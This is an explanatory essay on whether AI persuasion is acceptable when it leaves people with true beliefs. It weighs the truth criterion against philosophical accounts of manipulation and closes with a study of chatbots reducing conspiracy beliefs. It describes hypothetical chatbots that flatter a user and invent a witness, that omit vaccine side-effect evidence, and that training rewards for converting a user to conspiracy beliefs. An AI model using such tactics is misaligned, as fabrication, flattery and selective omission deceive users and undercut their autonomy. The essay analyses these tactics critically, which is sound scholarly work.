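# Is AI persuasion acceptable when it leaves people with true beliefs?

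## What the truth criterion says

The truth criterion is a proposed rule for judging how AI systems influence human belief. Under this rule, an influence is acceptable if the resulting belief is true, or at least closer to the truth than what the person believed before. The rule applies above all to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models (software that learns to write from enormous amounts of text) and can argue a point with one person for as long as that person wants. Its best-known support comes from experiments in which a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average. Bonnefon and Bago, in *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, welcomed this result as evidence of the good AI can do.

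In this role, truth is a proxy for legitimate influence. It is hard to observe whether an influence was legitimate, but often easy to check whether the resulting belief is true, at least for questions with settled answers.

### Why anyone needs a test

Chatbots change minds quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with an AI or a human persuader. The conversations in their opening study lasted a median of 14 minutes. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, some of whom were world champions in competitive debating. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes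 in human moral values* (2026), short conversations also shifted people's judgments of right and wrong, and the shift was still there 14 days later.

Forbidding all AI influence on beliefs would make little sense, since tutors and doctors also change beliefs as part of their work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), much of the influence that AI-generated content has on people is benign or even beneficial, and the worry is about changes that happen without a person's full awareness or consent. Someone therefore has to decide which changes are allowed.

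Developers decide which kinds of influence an AI system is trained to use, whether they intend to or not. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed this with a formal model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Developers train an AI system by rewarding some of its behaviour, and the usual methods treat what people want as fixed. If the system can change what people want, the developer has to decide whether to go by the person's judgment before the influence or after it, and that decision determines which kinds of influence the training rewards.

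In one example, an AI can either leave a man named Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but as a believer he would rate each further showing at +100. A system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will always convert him if there are more than two steps, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. A system that goes by Bob's initial views will leave him alone, but if he started out as a believer, it would show him conspiracy theories indefinitely.

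The numbers alone are not enough to decide which Bob to trust. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that looks desirable. Suppose the AI had been teaching Bob statistics, and he had loathed the lessons until he understood them. The pattern of −100 and +100 could be identical, but this Bob would end up with true beliefs and the original Bob with false ones. The truth criterion is an attempt to judge the influence by that difference.

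### Persuasion, manipulation, endorsement

The definitions that best fit this debate come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind. They define persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the person, unlike in coercion, could at least in theory resist. Some writers use the word more narrowly. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, reserves it for successful, intentional efforts that leave the other person some freedom, which excludes manipulation. The broad usage suits AI better, since it is unclear whether a chatbot intends anything.

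Rational persuasion works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. McKenna adds a condition from the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, that the person must change their mind *because* they recognise the reasons given. If someone hears a good case for higher taxes, is unconvinced, and later changes their mind after independent research, whoever made the case did not rationally persuade them.

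Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to weaken a person's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that it is hard to separate from other persuasion in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite solid health research and shame the client about their body in the same session. Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups their theories by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, trickery or pressure.

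Theories that treat manipulation as trickery come closest to the truth criterion, but even they supply only part of it. On Robert Noggle's version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, so the ideal for belief, taken alone, could suggest that people who are left with true beliefs have not been tricked. But Noggle also has ideals for emotion and attention, so a chatbot that gets a person to believe something true by making them feel groundless guilt counts as a manipulator on his account.

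Endorsement is a person's approval of a change in their belief and of how it came about. It matters because many theories of autonomy surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) hold that an attitude is a person's own only if they can reflect on it and endorse it. The standard objection is that manipulation can corrupt the reflection along with the attitude. The converted Bob, for example, endorses his conversion wholeheartedly. Some theorists respond by looking at the process that produced the attitude. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has proposed a test based on what the person would believe given full information and time to think. People also won't always notice that there is anything to approve or reject. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that a belief can depend on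 how an AI framed a question even when the person feels they arrived at it alone.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate two places where harm can arise. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. Process harm comes from how the persuader got them there, and lies in the damage to their autonomy or to the integrity of their thinking. In their scheme manipulation always does process harm and may do outcome harm. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still end badly: an AI gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person goes on to develop an eating disorder. (McKenna would quarrel with the clean bill of health for the process. He argues that a method may be likely to produce a rational change of mind and still be impermissible.)

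The truth criterion covers only one outcome of persuasion, which is whether the resulting belief is true. It misses the dieter's eating disorder, because the dieter's new belief about vegetables may be true. It also misses any harm in the process of persuasion. By contrast, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a process rule in its list of values for training a model. The rule permits influence only through legitimate means such as evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument, and it doesn't mention whether the resulting belief is true.

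### Three versions of the criterion

People who use truth as the test for persuasion apply it to different things. The simplest version is *conclusion-level truth*, which persuasion meets if the person ends up with a true belief, however that belief was produced. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) uses this version. The study paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader, human or AI, argued for one of the two options. It labelled the persuasion "truthful" if that option was right and "deceptive" if it was wrong, regardless of what the persuader wrote.

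A stricter form, *claim-level truth*, requires every statement the persuader makes to be accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a language model with web access scored the accuracy of AI persuaders' claims from 0 to 100. The mean score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50. A persuader can invent a story to support a true conclusion, or mislead people using only true statements, a practice known as paltering. McKenna gives the example of a historian who seems to be laying out the facts but picks only those that make a favoured figure look good.

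Under *evidential fit*, the influence passes if the person's confidence matches the evidence better than it did before. For example, suppose a woman with a 10% chance of having a certain infection tests positive on a test that is right 95% of the time, for infected and healthy people alike. A chatbot correctly explains to her that the chance is now about 68%. The influence passes because her confidence fits the evidence much better than before, even though she is in fact healthy and her belief is now further from the truth.

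Veritism, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* defines it, is the view that true belief, or accuracy where belief comes in degrees, is the only thing of final value in the realm of knowledge. A veritist therefore has to explain why fitting one's confidence to the evidence seems good in its own right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, veritists can reply that the principles of evidential support can be derived, piece by piece, from the pursuit of accuracy. Christopher Meacham objects that the derivations rest on decision rules that may be incompatible, and that some of those rules are not purely about truth. Either way, the case of the woman with the positive test shows why the choice between truth and evidential fit matters in a single conversation. Following the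 evidence should bring people closer to the truth over many cases, but it can take them further away in any one case.

### The accuracy gain

Belief comes in degrees, so "closer to the truth" needs a number. Let *b0* be a person's confidence in a claim before the conversation and *b1* their confidence afterwards, both between 0 and 1, and let *v* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The accuracy gain is

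(b0 − v)² − (b1 − v)²

Each bracket is the squared distance between confidence and truth, known as the Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy. A positive result means the person moved towards the truth, and a negative one means they moved away. For the woman with the positive test, the result is 0.01 − 0.46, or −0.45, so the chatbot receives a heavy penalty even though it did its job.

Squaring the distance from the truth keeps the measure from rewarding exaggeration. If someone honestly thinks a claim is 70% likely, their expected penalty under the squared score is lowest when they report exactly 70%. Under unsquared distance, it would be lowest when they report 100%. Squaring also gives more weight to shifts among people who are confidently wrong. A drop from 80% to 60% in belief in a false claim scores 0.28, while a drop from 30% to 10% scores 0.08.

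Suppose Ines and Paul are each 80% confident that NASA faked the moon landings. Ines reads about the reflectors that astronauts left on the lunar surface, which observatories still bounce lasers off, and her confidence falls to 60%. Paul talks to a chatbot that tells him a mind as sharp as his can see through the hoax story, then invents a retired engineer who spent twenty years looking for proof of the fraud and gave up. His confidence also falls to 60%. Both score 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

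Any formula that uses only the two confidence levels and the truth value will give Ines and Paul the same score, because all three are the same for both of them. Unsquared distance, for example, gives each of them 0.20. They differ only in the process that led to their beliefs.

Paul's case is plausible. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which an advisor tried to persuade people of an assigned answer. Of the strategies they examined, flattery was the most strongly associated with success. El-Sayed and colleagues list flattery among the ways an AI system builds trust and rapport, which help good and bad arguments equally.

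The stricter versions do somewhat better with Paul. Claim-level truth rules out the invented engineer but not the flattery, so a chatbot that dropped the engineer and flattered Paul more might get the same result and still meet the criterion. Evidential fit handles flattery, since a compliment to Paul is no evidence about the moon, but it has more trouble with the engineer. Paul has no particular reason to doubt the story, and if testimony he reasonably believes counts as part of his evidence, then his lower confidence fits that evidence quite well. To use this version, an evaluator must decide what counts as evidence and how much confidence it warrants, which makes the criterion much less simple.

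### Why the criterion appeals

Much of the truth criterion's appeal is its simplicity. Jones and colleagues asked each participant 30 questions on science, logic and probability and recorded an answer and a confidence rating for each. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and the researchers recorded the answers and ratings again. With these records and the answer key, anyone can work out who moved towards the truth. A judgment that a message was likely to degrade someone's reasoning is much more open to dispute. El-Sayed and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They consider process easier to target because outcomes have many causes and vary from person to person. Tracking calories, for example, helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight. Both positions seem right for the cases they consider, since the outcome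 of a quiz question is a single number, while the outcome of a diet may take years to appear.

A second attraction of the criterion is that it does not depend on how the person feels. Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of people's answers instead of their feelings about an argument, and there is good reason to distrust those feelings. Jones and colleagues found that people who never learned whether their answers were right went along with a consistently wrong AI 48% of the time, and with a consistently right one 38% of the time. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to serve human epistemic goals, including truth and the avoidance of error. Bob's approval changes as soon as the AI converts him, but the facts about the conspiracy stay the same, so a system that developers reward for accuracy gains nothing by changing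 his tastes.

Lastly, the criterion appears to separate teaching from deceiving, which is what most people want from such a rule. There is also some hope that truth has a natural advantage because true claims have more and better supporting evidence, a hypothesis at issue in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). In the quiz experiment, however, chance decided whether the persuader would argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Its task was the same in both cases, to get the quiz taker to pick the assigned option, and an AI that used bluster to argue for the wrong answer was free to use it for the right one. It seems odd to call the persuader a teacher when it would have argued just as hard for the opposite answer if assigned it.

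## Philosophical arguments for and against judging influence by its result

The quiz taker herself might not mind, because she wanted the right answer and got it. What the persuader would have argued on another day doesn't affect her score. The simplest argument for the truth criterion is that people who look into a question want to know what is true, so an influence that leaves them with the truth gives them what they wanted.

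Veritists can argue that if good evidence and reliable methods matter only because they tend to produce true beliefs, they add no value once someone has the true belief. Epistemologists call this the swamping problem and usually raise it as an objection to veritism. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, uses coffee to explain it. People want reliable machines because they want good coffee, but they value two identical cups equally even if only one came from a reliable machine. By the same reasoning, a true belief from a sound argument is no better than the same belief from a lucky guess or a flattering chatbot.

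Pritchard thinks the argument proves less than it seems to. Its first premise is that a thing people value only as a means adds nothing once the end is present. Its second is that, from the point of view of knowledge alone, every good feature of a belief is only a means to its truth. It follows that knowledge has no more *epistemic* value than true belief, but it may still be worth more ethically or practically. This matters for the truth criterion because whether persuasion is acceptable is not a purely epistemic question. The veritist could be right about the value of belief and the criterion could still be wrong, if flattering Paul into the truth about the moon landings was disrespectful or served him badly later on.

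### Goldman and the jury

Alvin Goldman, the leading defender of veritism, drew on it in his 1991 paper "Epistemic Paternalism" to reject a norm that most people would accept. The norm is roughly that if one person controls the evidence on a question that another has to decide, and could easily share it, then from a purely epistemic point of view she should share all of it. Goldman's main example is the courtroom, where a judge who keeps evidence from a jury breaks the norm on purpose, as Joshi (2025) explains in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*. American courts may exclude hearsay, a defendant's past crimes and testimony about his character, even when these bear on the case. *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001) describes such rules as blindfolding jurors.

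Goldman starts from veritism, the view that a practice of sharing or withholding evidence is epistemically good in so far as it leads people to true beliefs and away from false ones. He adds that some relevant information predictably misleads people because they give it too much weight. The argument also requires that the person in control can recognise such information in advance. If all of this holds, withholding evidence will sometimes be the better practice. Goldman calls this epistemic paternalism, which *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* describes as a controller of communication substituting their own judgment for the audience's to improve the audience's beliefs.

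The claim about the audience can hold even if jurors are not foolish. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* presents a formal model in which processing evidence takes jurors effort, so the judge excludes some of it to focus them on what has more bearing on the verdict.

The replies vary in strength. One is that the jury is an unusual case. Pritchard, following Goldman himself, notes that the restrictions on jurors mainly benefit defendants, whereas paternalists usually restrict people for their own good. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, adds that courts tell jurors about the restrictions, so jurors know that lawyers may be leaving things out. He also thinks that jurors care most about getting the verdict right and would agree to rules that help them do so. A chatbot that omits inconvenient evidence without telling its user has no such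 understanding with them.

The judge also doesn't choose the verdict. She rules on kinds of evidence, usually without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. If a judge were sure of the defendant's guilt and excluded whatever might help him so that the jury would convict, it would be a scandal even if he were guilty. The truth criterion would still accept it, because the jury would end up with a true belief. Goldman asked when, in general, controlling communication helps or harms true belief. His argument therefore supports a criterion for practices, under which a way of influencing people is acceptable if it generally leads them to the truth. It gives much less support to judging a single conversation by whether the person ended up with a true belief.

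Joshi disputes the claim about the controller. Evidence on one topic affects what people conclude about others, so interfering with it to improve one belief can distort their reasoning on other topics. He calls these effects spillovers. For example, a chatbot might hide the fact that a laboratory once mishandled its data, because the fact would make a user doubt a drug that really does work. The user is then right about the drug but will trust the laboratory's other results too much. To justify withholding evidence, the controller would have to foresee such effects, and Joshi thinks hardly anyone can. He keeps truth as the standard, as veritists do, but argues that secret editing will rarely meet it.

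Another reply is that better beliefs may not justify interference at all. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock says the epistemic paternalist can value better beliefs either for their contribution to the person's wellbeing or for their epistemic value. If the reason is wellbeing, the paternalist has to show that the person's life goes better, not only that the belief is true. If it is epistemic value, it's unclear why that should outweigh someone's wish to inquire in their own way. On who may interfere, Croce argues against restricting the entitlement to experts, which suggests that knowing the answer isn't quite the qualification that matters.

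### What a true opinion lacks

In Plato's *Meno* (97a–98a), Socrates compares a man who knows the road to Larissa with a man who has never travelled it but has a correct opinion about which way it goes. Either of them will get you there. Meno then wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more highly than correct opinion. Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which supposedly ran away unless someone tied them down. True opinions do a lot of good while they last, but people tend to lose them unless they work out why the opinions are true.

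The first half of the passage favours the truth criterion, since only the truth of the opinion matters at the fork in the road. The second half is about what happens afterwards. In the earlier example, Ines became less sure that the moon landing was a hoax because she read about the lunar reflectors, and Paul because he believed a flattering chatbot's story about an engineer. If a friend challenges Ines, she can mention the reflectors. If Paul looks for the engineer, he will find nobody, and his confidence in the hoax may return to 80% or go higher, because he now has a real example of being lied to about the moon.

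Breakey describes the same weakness in beliefs that rest on a selective case. The person does not know the arguments on both sides, so the belief is vulnerable when the missing evidence turns up. Leaving out evidence because of a person's blind spot also leaves the blind spot in place, and can make it worse. Someone with a naively idealistic picture of science will idealize it even more if they never see scientists disagree. And if the person discovers the omission, they will probably stop trusting a source that was otherwise good for them. Breakey, borrowing a distinction from the philosopher David Godden, says selective persuasion can improve someone's epistemic *situation* while worsening their epistemic *agency*.

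A veritist can accept nearly all of this. If the trouble with Paul's belief is that it won't last, an evaluator should measure it again in a month. If the trouble is his blind spot, the evaluator should also check his beliefs about other conspiracy theories. Pritchard reads Socrates as making a claim about the practical value of knowledge, and that value shows up in later results. So the *Meno* argument shows that truth at the end of a conversation is not sufficient and what else to measure, but it gives defenders of the criterion no reason to abandon it. The argument also doesn't apply if Paul never looks for the engineer, never meets a clever hoax believer and stays at 60% for life. Anyone who thinks the chatbot wronged him even then needs a different reason.

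### Who decides what is true

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) objects to "objective" definitions of deception, which count speech as deceptive when it leads someone to believe something false or contrary to the available evidence. Such a definition is more or less the truth criterion in reverse, and he argues that it would allow, and might even require, behaviour that most people would call deceptive. His example is an AI system that conceals evidence about vaccine side effects in order to promote the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. Because that belief is justified, the concealment does not count as deceptive under the objective definition.

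Tarsney's concern is who would be in charge of paternalism, and he does not claim that it is always wrong. To tell benign paternalism from malign deception, somebody has to make controversial judgments about which beliefs are justified. He thinks paternalism is generally unnecessary where those judgments are not controversial. So letting AI systems be paternalistic in effect means tuning them to promote whatever their developers or regulators believe.

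The weakest step in Tarsney's argument is the claim that paternalism is unnecessary in uncontroversial cases. No serious historian doubts the moon landings, but many people do. Tarsney could reply that these people need better arguments and that nobody has to hide anything from them. This seems plausible, but it's a guess about how people respond to honest arguments, and evidence could overturn it.

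His alternative is to compare people's beliefs with what they would endorse in good circumstances. A person is in *semi-ideal conditions* with respect to a question if she has been given all the available information relevant to it and has had enough time to deliberate, given its difficulty. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. An AI's statement is *deceptive* with respect to a question if it tends to move her beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. It is *manipulative* with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour in that choice further from what she would endorse in those conditions. To endorse a belief or choice is to judge, from that better-informed position, that it is rational or otherwise appropriate for her in her actual circumstances.

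The conditions are only *semi*-ideal because Tarsney doesn't assume that the person reasons well or draws the right conclusions from what she has read. He wants researchers to be able to put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they come to believe, without first settling what a rational person would think.

Tarsney's own vaccine example is a good test. Suppose Maria is 60% confident that a new vaccine is safe enough for her son. A chatbot tells her about the successful trials but not the side effects, and her confidence rises to 80%. If she would settle at 85% with all the published data and a week to think, the chatbot has moved her from 25 points away from that figure to 5 points away. On Tarsney's definition, it did not deceive her about the vaccine's safety, even though it did exactly what he warns against in his example. If the side-effect data would instead have worried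 her and she would have settled at 50%, the chatbot has moved her from 10 points away to 30, and its statement counts as deceptive whatever the experts think. If the vaccine is in fact safe, the accuracy gain is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 in both versions, and the chatbot meets the truth criterion in both.

So Tarsney has changed the standard to the beliefs people would themselves endorse on reflection, but he still judges influence by its result. He says so openly, contrasting his definition, which looks at outcome, with one that looks at process by asking whether the speaker bypassed the person's deliberation. He doesn't object if an AI system leads people to beliefs that meet his standard by playing on their intuitions.

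The definition can still apply to the chatbot, but only if the evaluator asks what Maria believes about side effects. Because the conversation looked like a full account, the chatbot's silence about side effects probably left her more confident that there are none, which she would not believe with the data in front of her. A defender of the truth criterion can make the same argument, since Maria now has a true belief about safety and a false one about side effects. In both cases, a lot depends on the evaluator thinking to ask about the second belief.

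Tarsney's account can also count honest persuasion as deception. Because Tarsney doesn't assume good reasoning, a determined moon-hoax believer might read everything, think for a month and end up 90% sure of the hoax. An honest chatbot that had lowered her confidence from 80% to 60% by telling her about the reflectors would then count as having deceived her. Tarsney can reply that she would also have read about the reflectors during that month, but they might not have lowered her confidence. A veritist will think this problem arises because Tarsney doesn't ask whether the belief is true.

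Tarsney's argument does not rule out the truth criterion on settled questions, at least as one test among others. It does seem to defeat the criterion as a rule for developers to apply to their own systems on contested questions, because there "true" can only mean what the developer believes is true. His alternative has a practical drawback, since he estimates that evaluating even a single model would take thousands of hours of human work.

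### Good reasons, wrongly given

Deceiving people into believing something true is relatively easy to condemn. It is harder to see what could be wrong with persuasion when every statement is accurate, the conclusion is true and the person changes their mind for good reasons.

Breakey's example is a conversation about abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice and knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason to doubt her position. She accepts the facts but thinks he would be mistaken to draw that conclusion from them, so she keeps them to herself. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation* and defines it by five conditions:

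1. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a thesis.
2. She sincerely holds the thesis to be true and justified.
3. She knows of accurate information that the other person might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this information out, for fear that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave such things out.

If the company's instructions can stand in for the chatbot's aims, Maria's chatbot fits all five. Its statements about the trials were accurate, so it meets claim-level truth, and the vaccine is safe, so it also meets conclusion-level truth. If the full evidence supports a confidence of around 85%, it meets evidential fit too, because she ended up closer to that figure than she started. The case still seems wrong even though it passes all three versions of the truth criterion, which strongly suggests that truth is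 not enough to make persuasion acceptable.

Breakey gives three reasons for thinking it wrong, all to do with autonomy. The tactic depends on secrecy, since a persuader who announced what she was leaving out would be less persuasive, and so the other person cannot have consented to it. It also treats him as someone whose reasoning has to be worked around, when he is entitled to reach his own conclusion and might even have corrected hers. Lastly, the choices he goes on to make are less his own if someone else has picked the evidence behind them. (Whatever personal reasons he had for his old belief never get a hearing.)

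Leaving things out is not always manipulation. A persuader may be short of time, or may put her strongest points first. People expect salespeople and politicians to give one side, and a scientist can reasonably leave out pseudoscience. These exceptions do little to excuse chatbots. A chatbot can go on for as long as the user likes, so lack of time is rarely an excuse, and it's unclear what users expect of it. Breakey's closest example is a doctor, whom patients expect to focus on medical science but who must also tell them whatever they would find relevant to their decision. People who ask a chatbot about vaccines probably think of it as more like a doctor than a car salesman.

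The obvious reply is that the belief is true and that true beliefs matter, sometimes a great deal. Breakey allows that this might justify the tactic in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes. But people don't ordinarily think good consequences are enough to override someone's consent and autonomy, and he sees no reason to make an exception for persuasion. Someone who cares only about results will ask what Bob has lost. Breakey can answer partly in terms of results, because Bob's belief is fragile and Anna has given up a chance to find out whether she is wrong. The second loss could be serious, since people tend to overrate the accuracy of their own opinions. Even without these losses, Breakey would say that Anna wronged Bob, and the veritist would disagree.

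Mitchell and Douglas (2024) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*. They list five features that plausibly make an influence wrong: it interferes with someone's autonomy, induces a mistake, treats the person as less than an equal, causes harm, or comes from someone who has no standing to influence them in that way. They then look for these features in cases where the persuader only gives reasons.

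Mitchell and Douglas discuss a case from the philosopher Claudia Mills, in which a politician talks about jobs in a blue-collar neighbourhood and mentions his support for gay rights only to a gay and lesbian lobbying group, without telling that group about his planned cuts to AIDS research. Mills found this acceptable, since nobody can cover everything at every rally. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he chooses his topics to win votes, and these may not be the topics the audience considers most important. Each audience might end up with an entirely true belief about the policy he discussed, but still be misled into thinking he had nothing else to say that they would care about. Mitchell makes the same point elsewhere about online targeting, where a campaign that uses only rational persuasion can still mislead by choosing who sees which arguments. A chatbot can make that choice separately for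 each person.

Another case involves no false impression. Bertha has just found out that she is pregnant and doesn't know whether to continue the pregnancy. Alice, an acquaintance, turns up unasked with strong reasons for one of the options. It isn't Alice's place to press them, and by coming so early she makes it harder for Bertha to think the matter through for herself first. If she had come after Bertha decided, she would have implied that Bertha had decided wrongly. Checking whether Bertha's beliefs are true would not reveal what Alice did wrong. Chatbots have a partial defence, since users mostly ask for their advice, but it would not cover an assistant that inferred a pregnancy from someone's shopping and raised the subject itself.

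Mitchell and Douglas call these wrongs *pro tanto*, meaning that the act is wrong unless some stronger consideration justifies it. A true belief could be that consideration. If Alice knew that one of the options would endanger Bertha's life, most people would want her to speak up. So the argument shows that leaving someone with a true belief doesn't always justify the influence, but it doesn't settle how often it does.

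### Who supplies the arguments

The cases so far involve one persuader and one audience. McKenna is more worried about the same few persuaders talking to everyone. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, he deliberately takes a favourable case, in which companies use AI to give people genuine reasons for conclusions the companies themselves accept. He sees nothing irrational in users changing their minds in response, because they have met new arguments and there is no general reason to trust AI less than people, who also lie and make mistakes.

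McKenna worries about the supply of arguments. The Sophists of ancient Greece taught argument for money and, at least by reputation, would argue for whatever the customer wanted. A language model does something similar at enormous scale. McKenna describes the arguments in circulation as a "marketplace of arguments", which works well when it contains a fair sample of the considerations on each side. People need time and effort to add arguments to it, while AI systems can add huge numbers within minutes. Only a handful of companies have the resources to build the leading systems, so those companies could largely determine which arguments people come across, even if they mean well and promote only what they think is true.

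A million conversations like Maria's might each pass the truth criterion, since each leaves someone with a true belief about the vaccine. A veritist can still worry that the companies will sometimes be wrong and there may be nobody left to notice. McKenna discusses a version of this worry from John Stuart Mill, who held that people who know only their own side of a question don't really understand it. On this view, a society where nobody knows the other side is in trouble. McKenna is undecided, because he can't see how the availability of AI summaries would make people stop arguing for themselves. Koralus (2025) is more confident. He argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that AI systems which steer people towards supposedly right outcomes would inhibit the decentralised learning through which humans find things out. If he is right, the veritist has her own reasons to object, since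 following the criterion would make the truth harder to find in the long run.

Part of the worry, though, is about power rather than error. The Blog of the APA's *On Epistemic Domination* (2025) points out that the ability to control the flow of evidence is itself a substantial kind of power. A company that was right about everything would still have it. Accuracy therefore doesn't answer someone who objects to the power itself, and the veritist can only deny that such power matters.

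McKenna reports an argument by the philosopher Ari Deller that beliefs people form on the basis of AI-generated arguments can't amount to knowledge, even when they are true. Jewellers used to identify diamonds by how well they conduct heat, which worked until manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, which also passes the test. Similarly, Deller expects AI systems to become so good at arguing for anything that the persuasiveness of an argument will no longer be a sign that it is sound. People might then hold many true opinions that aren't tied down by reasons, as the *Meno* says knowledge must be.

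McKenna (2026), in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, accepts Deller's conclusion but disagrees about the cause. He argues that moissanite spoiled the diamond test because it was so common, and that arguments only as good as human ones would have the same effect in sufficient quantity. He adds that intellectuals also produce persuasive arguments for incompatible conclusions, so many of those arguments must be bad, but the rest of us are protected because intellectuals produce them slowly. McKenna objects that Deller's version relies on future systems being far more persuasive than people, which may not happen. That objection is weaker now that AI persuaders have beaten champion debaters in text conversations, but McKenna's own version doesn't require AI to be more persuasive than people.

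McKenna also argues that any agreed conditions for acceptable AI persuasion would presumably include something about truth, and that people would then disagree about whether a given system met them. He imagines a public health body using chatbots to promote a new vaccine. Anyone who doubts the vaccine will conclude that the body has broken the rule, and will campaign against the chatbots as well as the vaccine. This suggests that the true-belief criterion can't settle disputes on contested questions, as people want a rule to do, though it doesn't show that the criterion gives the wrong answers.

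### Whether truth is necessary

The objections so far mostly concern whether a true result is enough. A true result might also be a minimum requirement, which would make any influence that leaves someone with a false belief unacceptable, however it worked.

Mitchell and Douglas give an example of misleading someone with true statements. Charles wants to know whether the shop round the corner is open. Daphne has just walked past and seen that it is closed, but she wants him to think otherwise without lying to him. She tells him that the shop is normally open at this time, that the sign in its window lists the current hour, that it's a weekday, and that none of the regular customers he has talked to today mentioned a closure. All of this is true, and Charles concludes that the shop is open. Daphne is paltering, which a standard that requires only true claims would permit but one that requires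 true conclusions would not.

In a variant of this case, Daphne has not walked past the shop. She tells Charles the same things because they are the best evidence she has. He forms the same false belief and makes the same wasted trip, and the accuracy gain is equally negative, but this Daphne has done nothing wrong. The same is true of the chatbot that correctly told a healthy woman there was a 68% chance she was infected. A true conclusion therefore cannot be a minimum requirement for acceptable persuasion, since both of them would fail it along with the dishonest Daphne.

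Claim-level truth does not seem strictly necessary either. A teacher who repeats a textbook figure that later turns out to be wrong has said something false in good faith. A weaker requirement is more plausible, such as the proposal by Evans and colleagues, cited by Tarsney, that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The teacher and the honest Daphne both meet that standard, but so does the dishonest Daphne, which is why Tarsney thinks it isn't enough.

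Tarsney's definition doesn't separate the two Daphnes. If the shop had posted the closure on its website, Charles would have known about it in semi-ideal conditions, so both women moved him away from what he would have believed. Tarsney deliberately leaves out the speaker's state of mind because philosophers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions. But evaluators can draw a rough version of the distinction without settling that dispute, because they can often check what information a chatbot had available. If the closure notice was among its search results and the chatbot didn't mention it, it behaved like the first Daphne.

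When the evaluators can't check directly whether Daphne is honest, they can learn very little about it from one listener's false belief. They could learn more from a hundred conversations, because an honest Daphne's evidence will usually lead listeners to the truth, while a dishonest Daphne's listeners will be wrong whenever she needs them to be.

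## Experiments that talk people out of conspiracy theories

A true belief may be fragile, and it may leave a blind spot. A veritist would respond by measuring the belief again later and checking other beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand did both in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), the best-known evidence for the truth criterion.

Many psychologists would have expected the experiment to fail. According to a popular account, people believe conspiracy theories because the theories satisfy needs, such as the wish to feel in control or to be unusual, so facts do little to change their minds. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier rebuttals had been too generic. Believers tend to know a lot about their theory, and two people may believe the same theory for different reasons. A language model can tailor its rebuttal to the reasons a particular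 person gives.

### How the experiment worked

Each participant described in their own words a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized the description in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers dropped people who had not described a conspiracy theory or who rated theirs below 50, which left 2,190 believers across two studies.

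The researchers then assigned about 60% of the believers at random to the treatment. These people had three rounds of written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers gave the model each person's reasons and confidence rating and told it to "very effectively persuade" them to give up the theory. Everyone else had three rounds with the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better pets. Without this control group, the researchers could not have told whether the arguments had worked or whether people who give a high rating tend to give a lower one the second time.

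In the first study, confidence fell 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. Treated people lost about a fifth of their initial confidence, compared with 1% to 3% in the control groups. In the first study, 27% of treated believers ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Most treated believers therefore still leaned towards their theory or were undecided.

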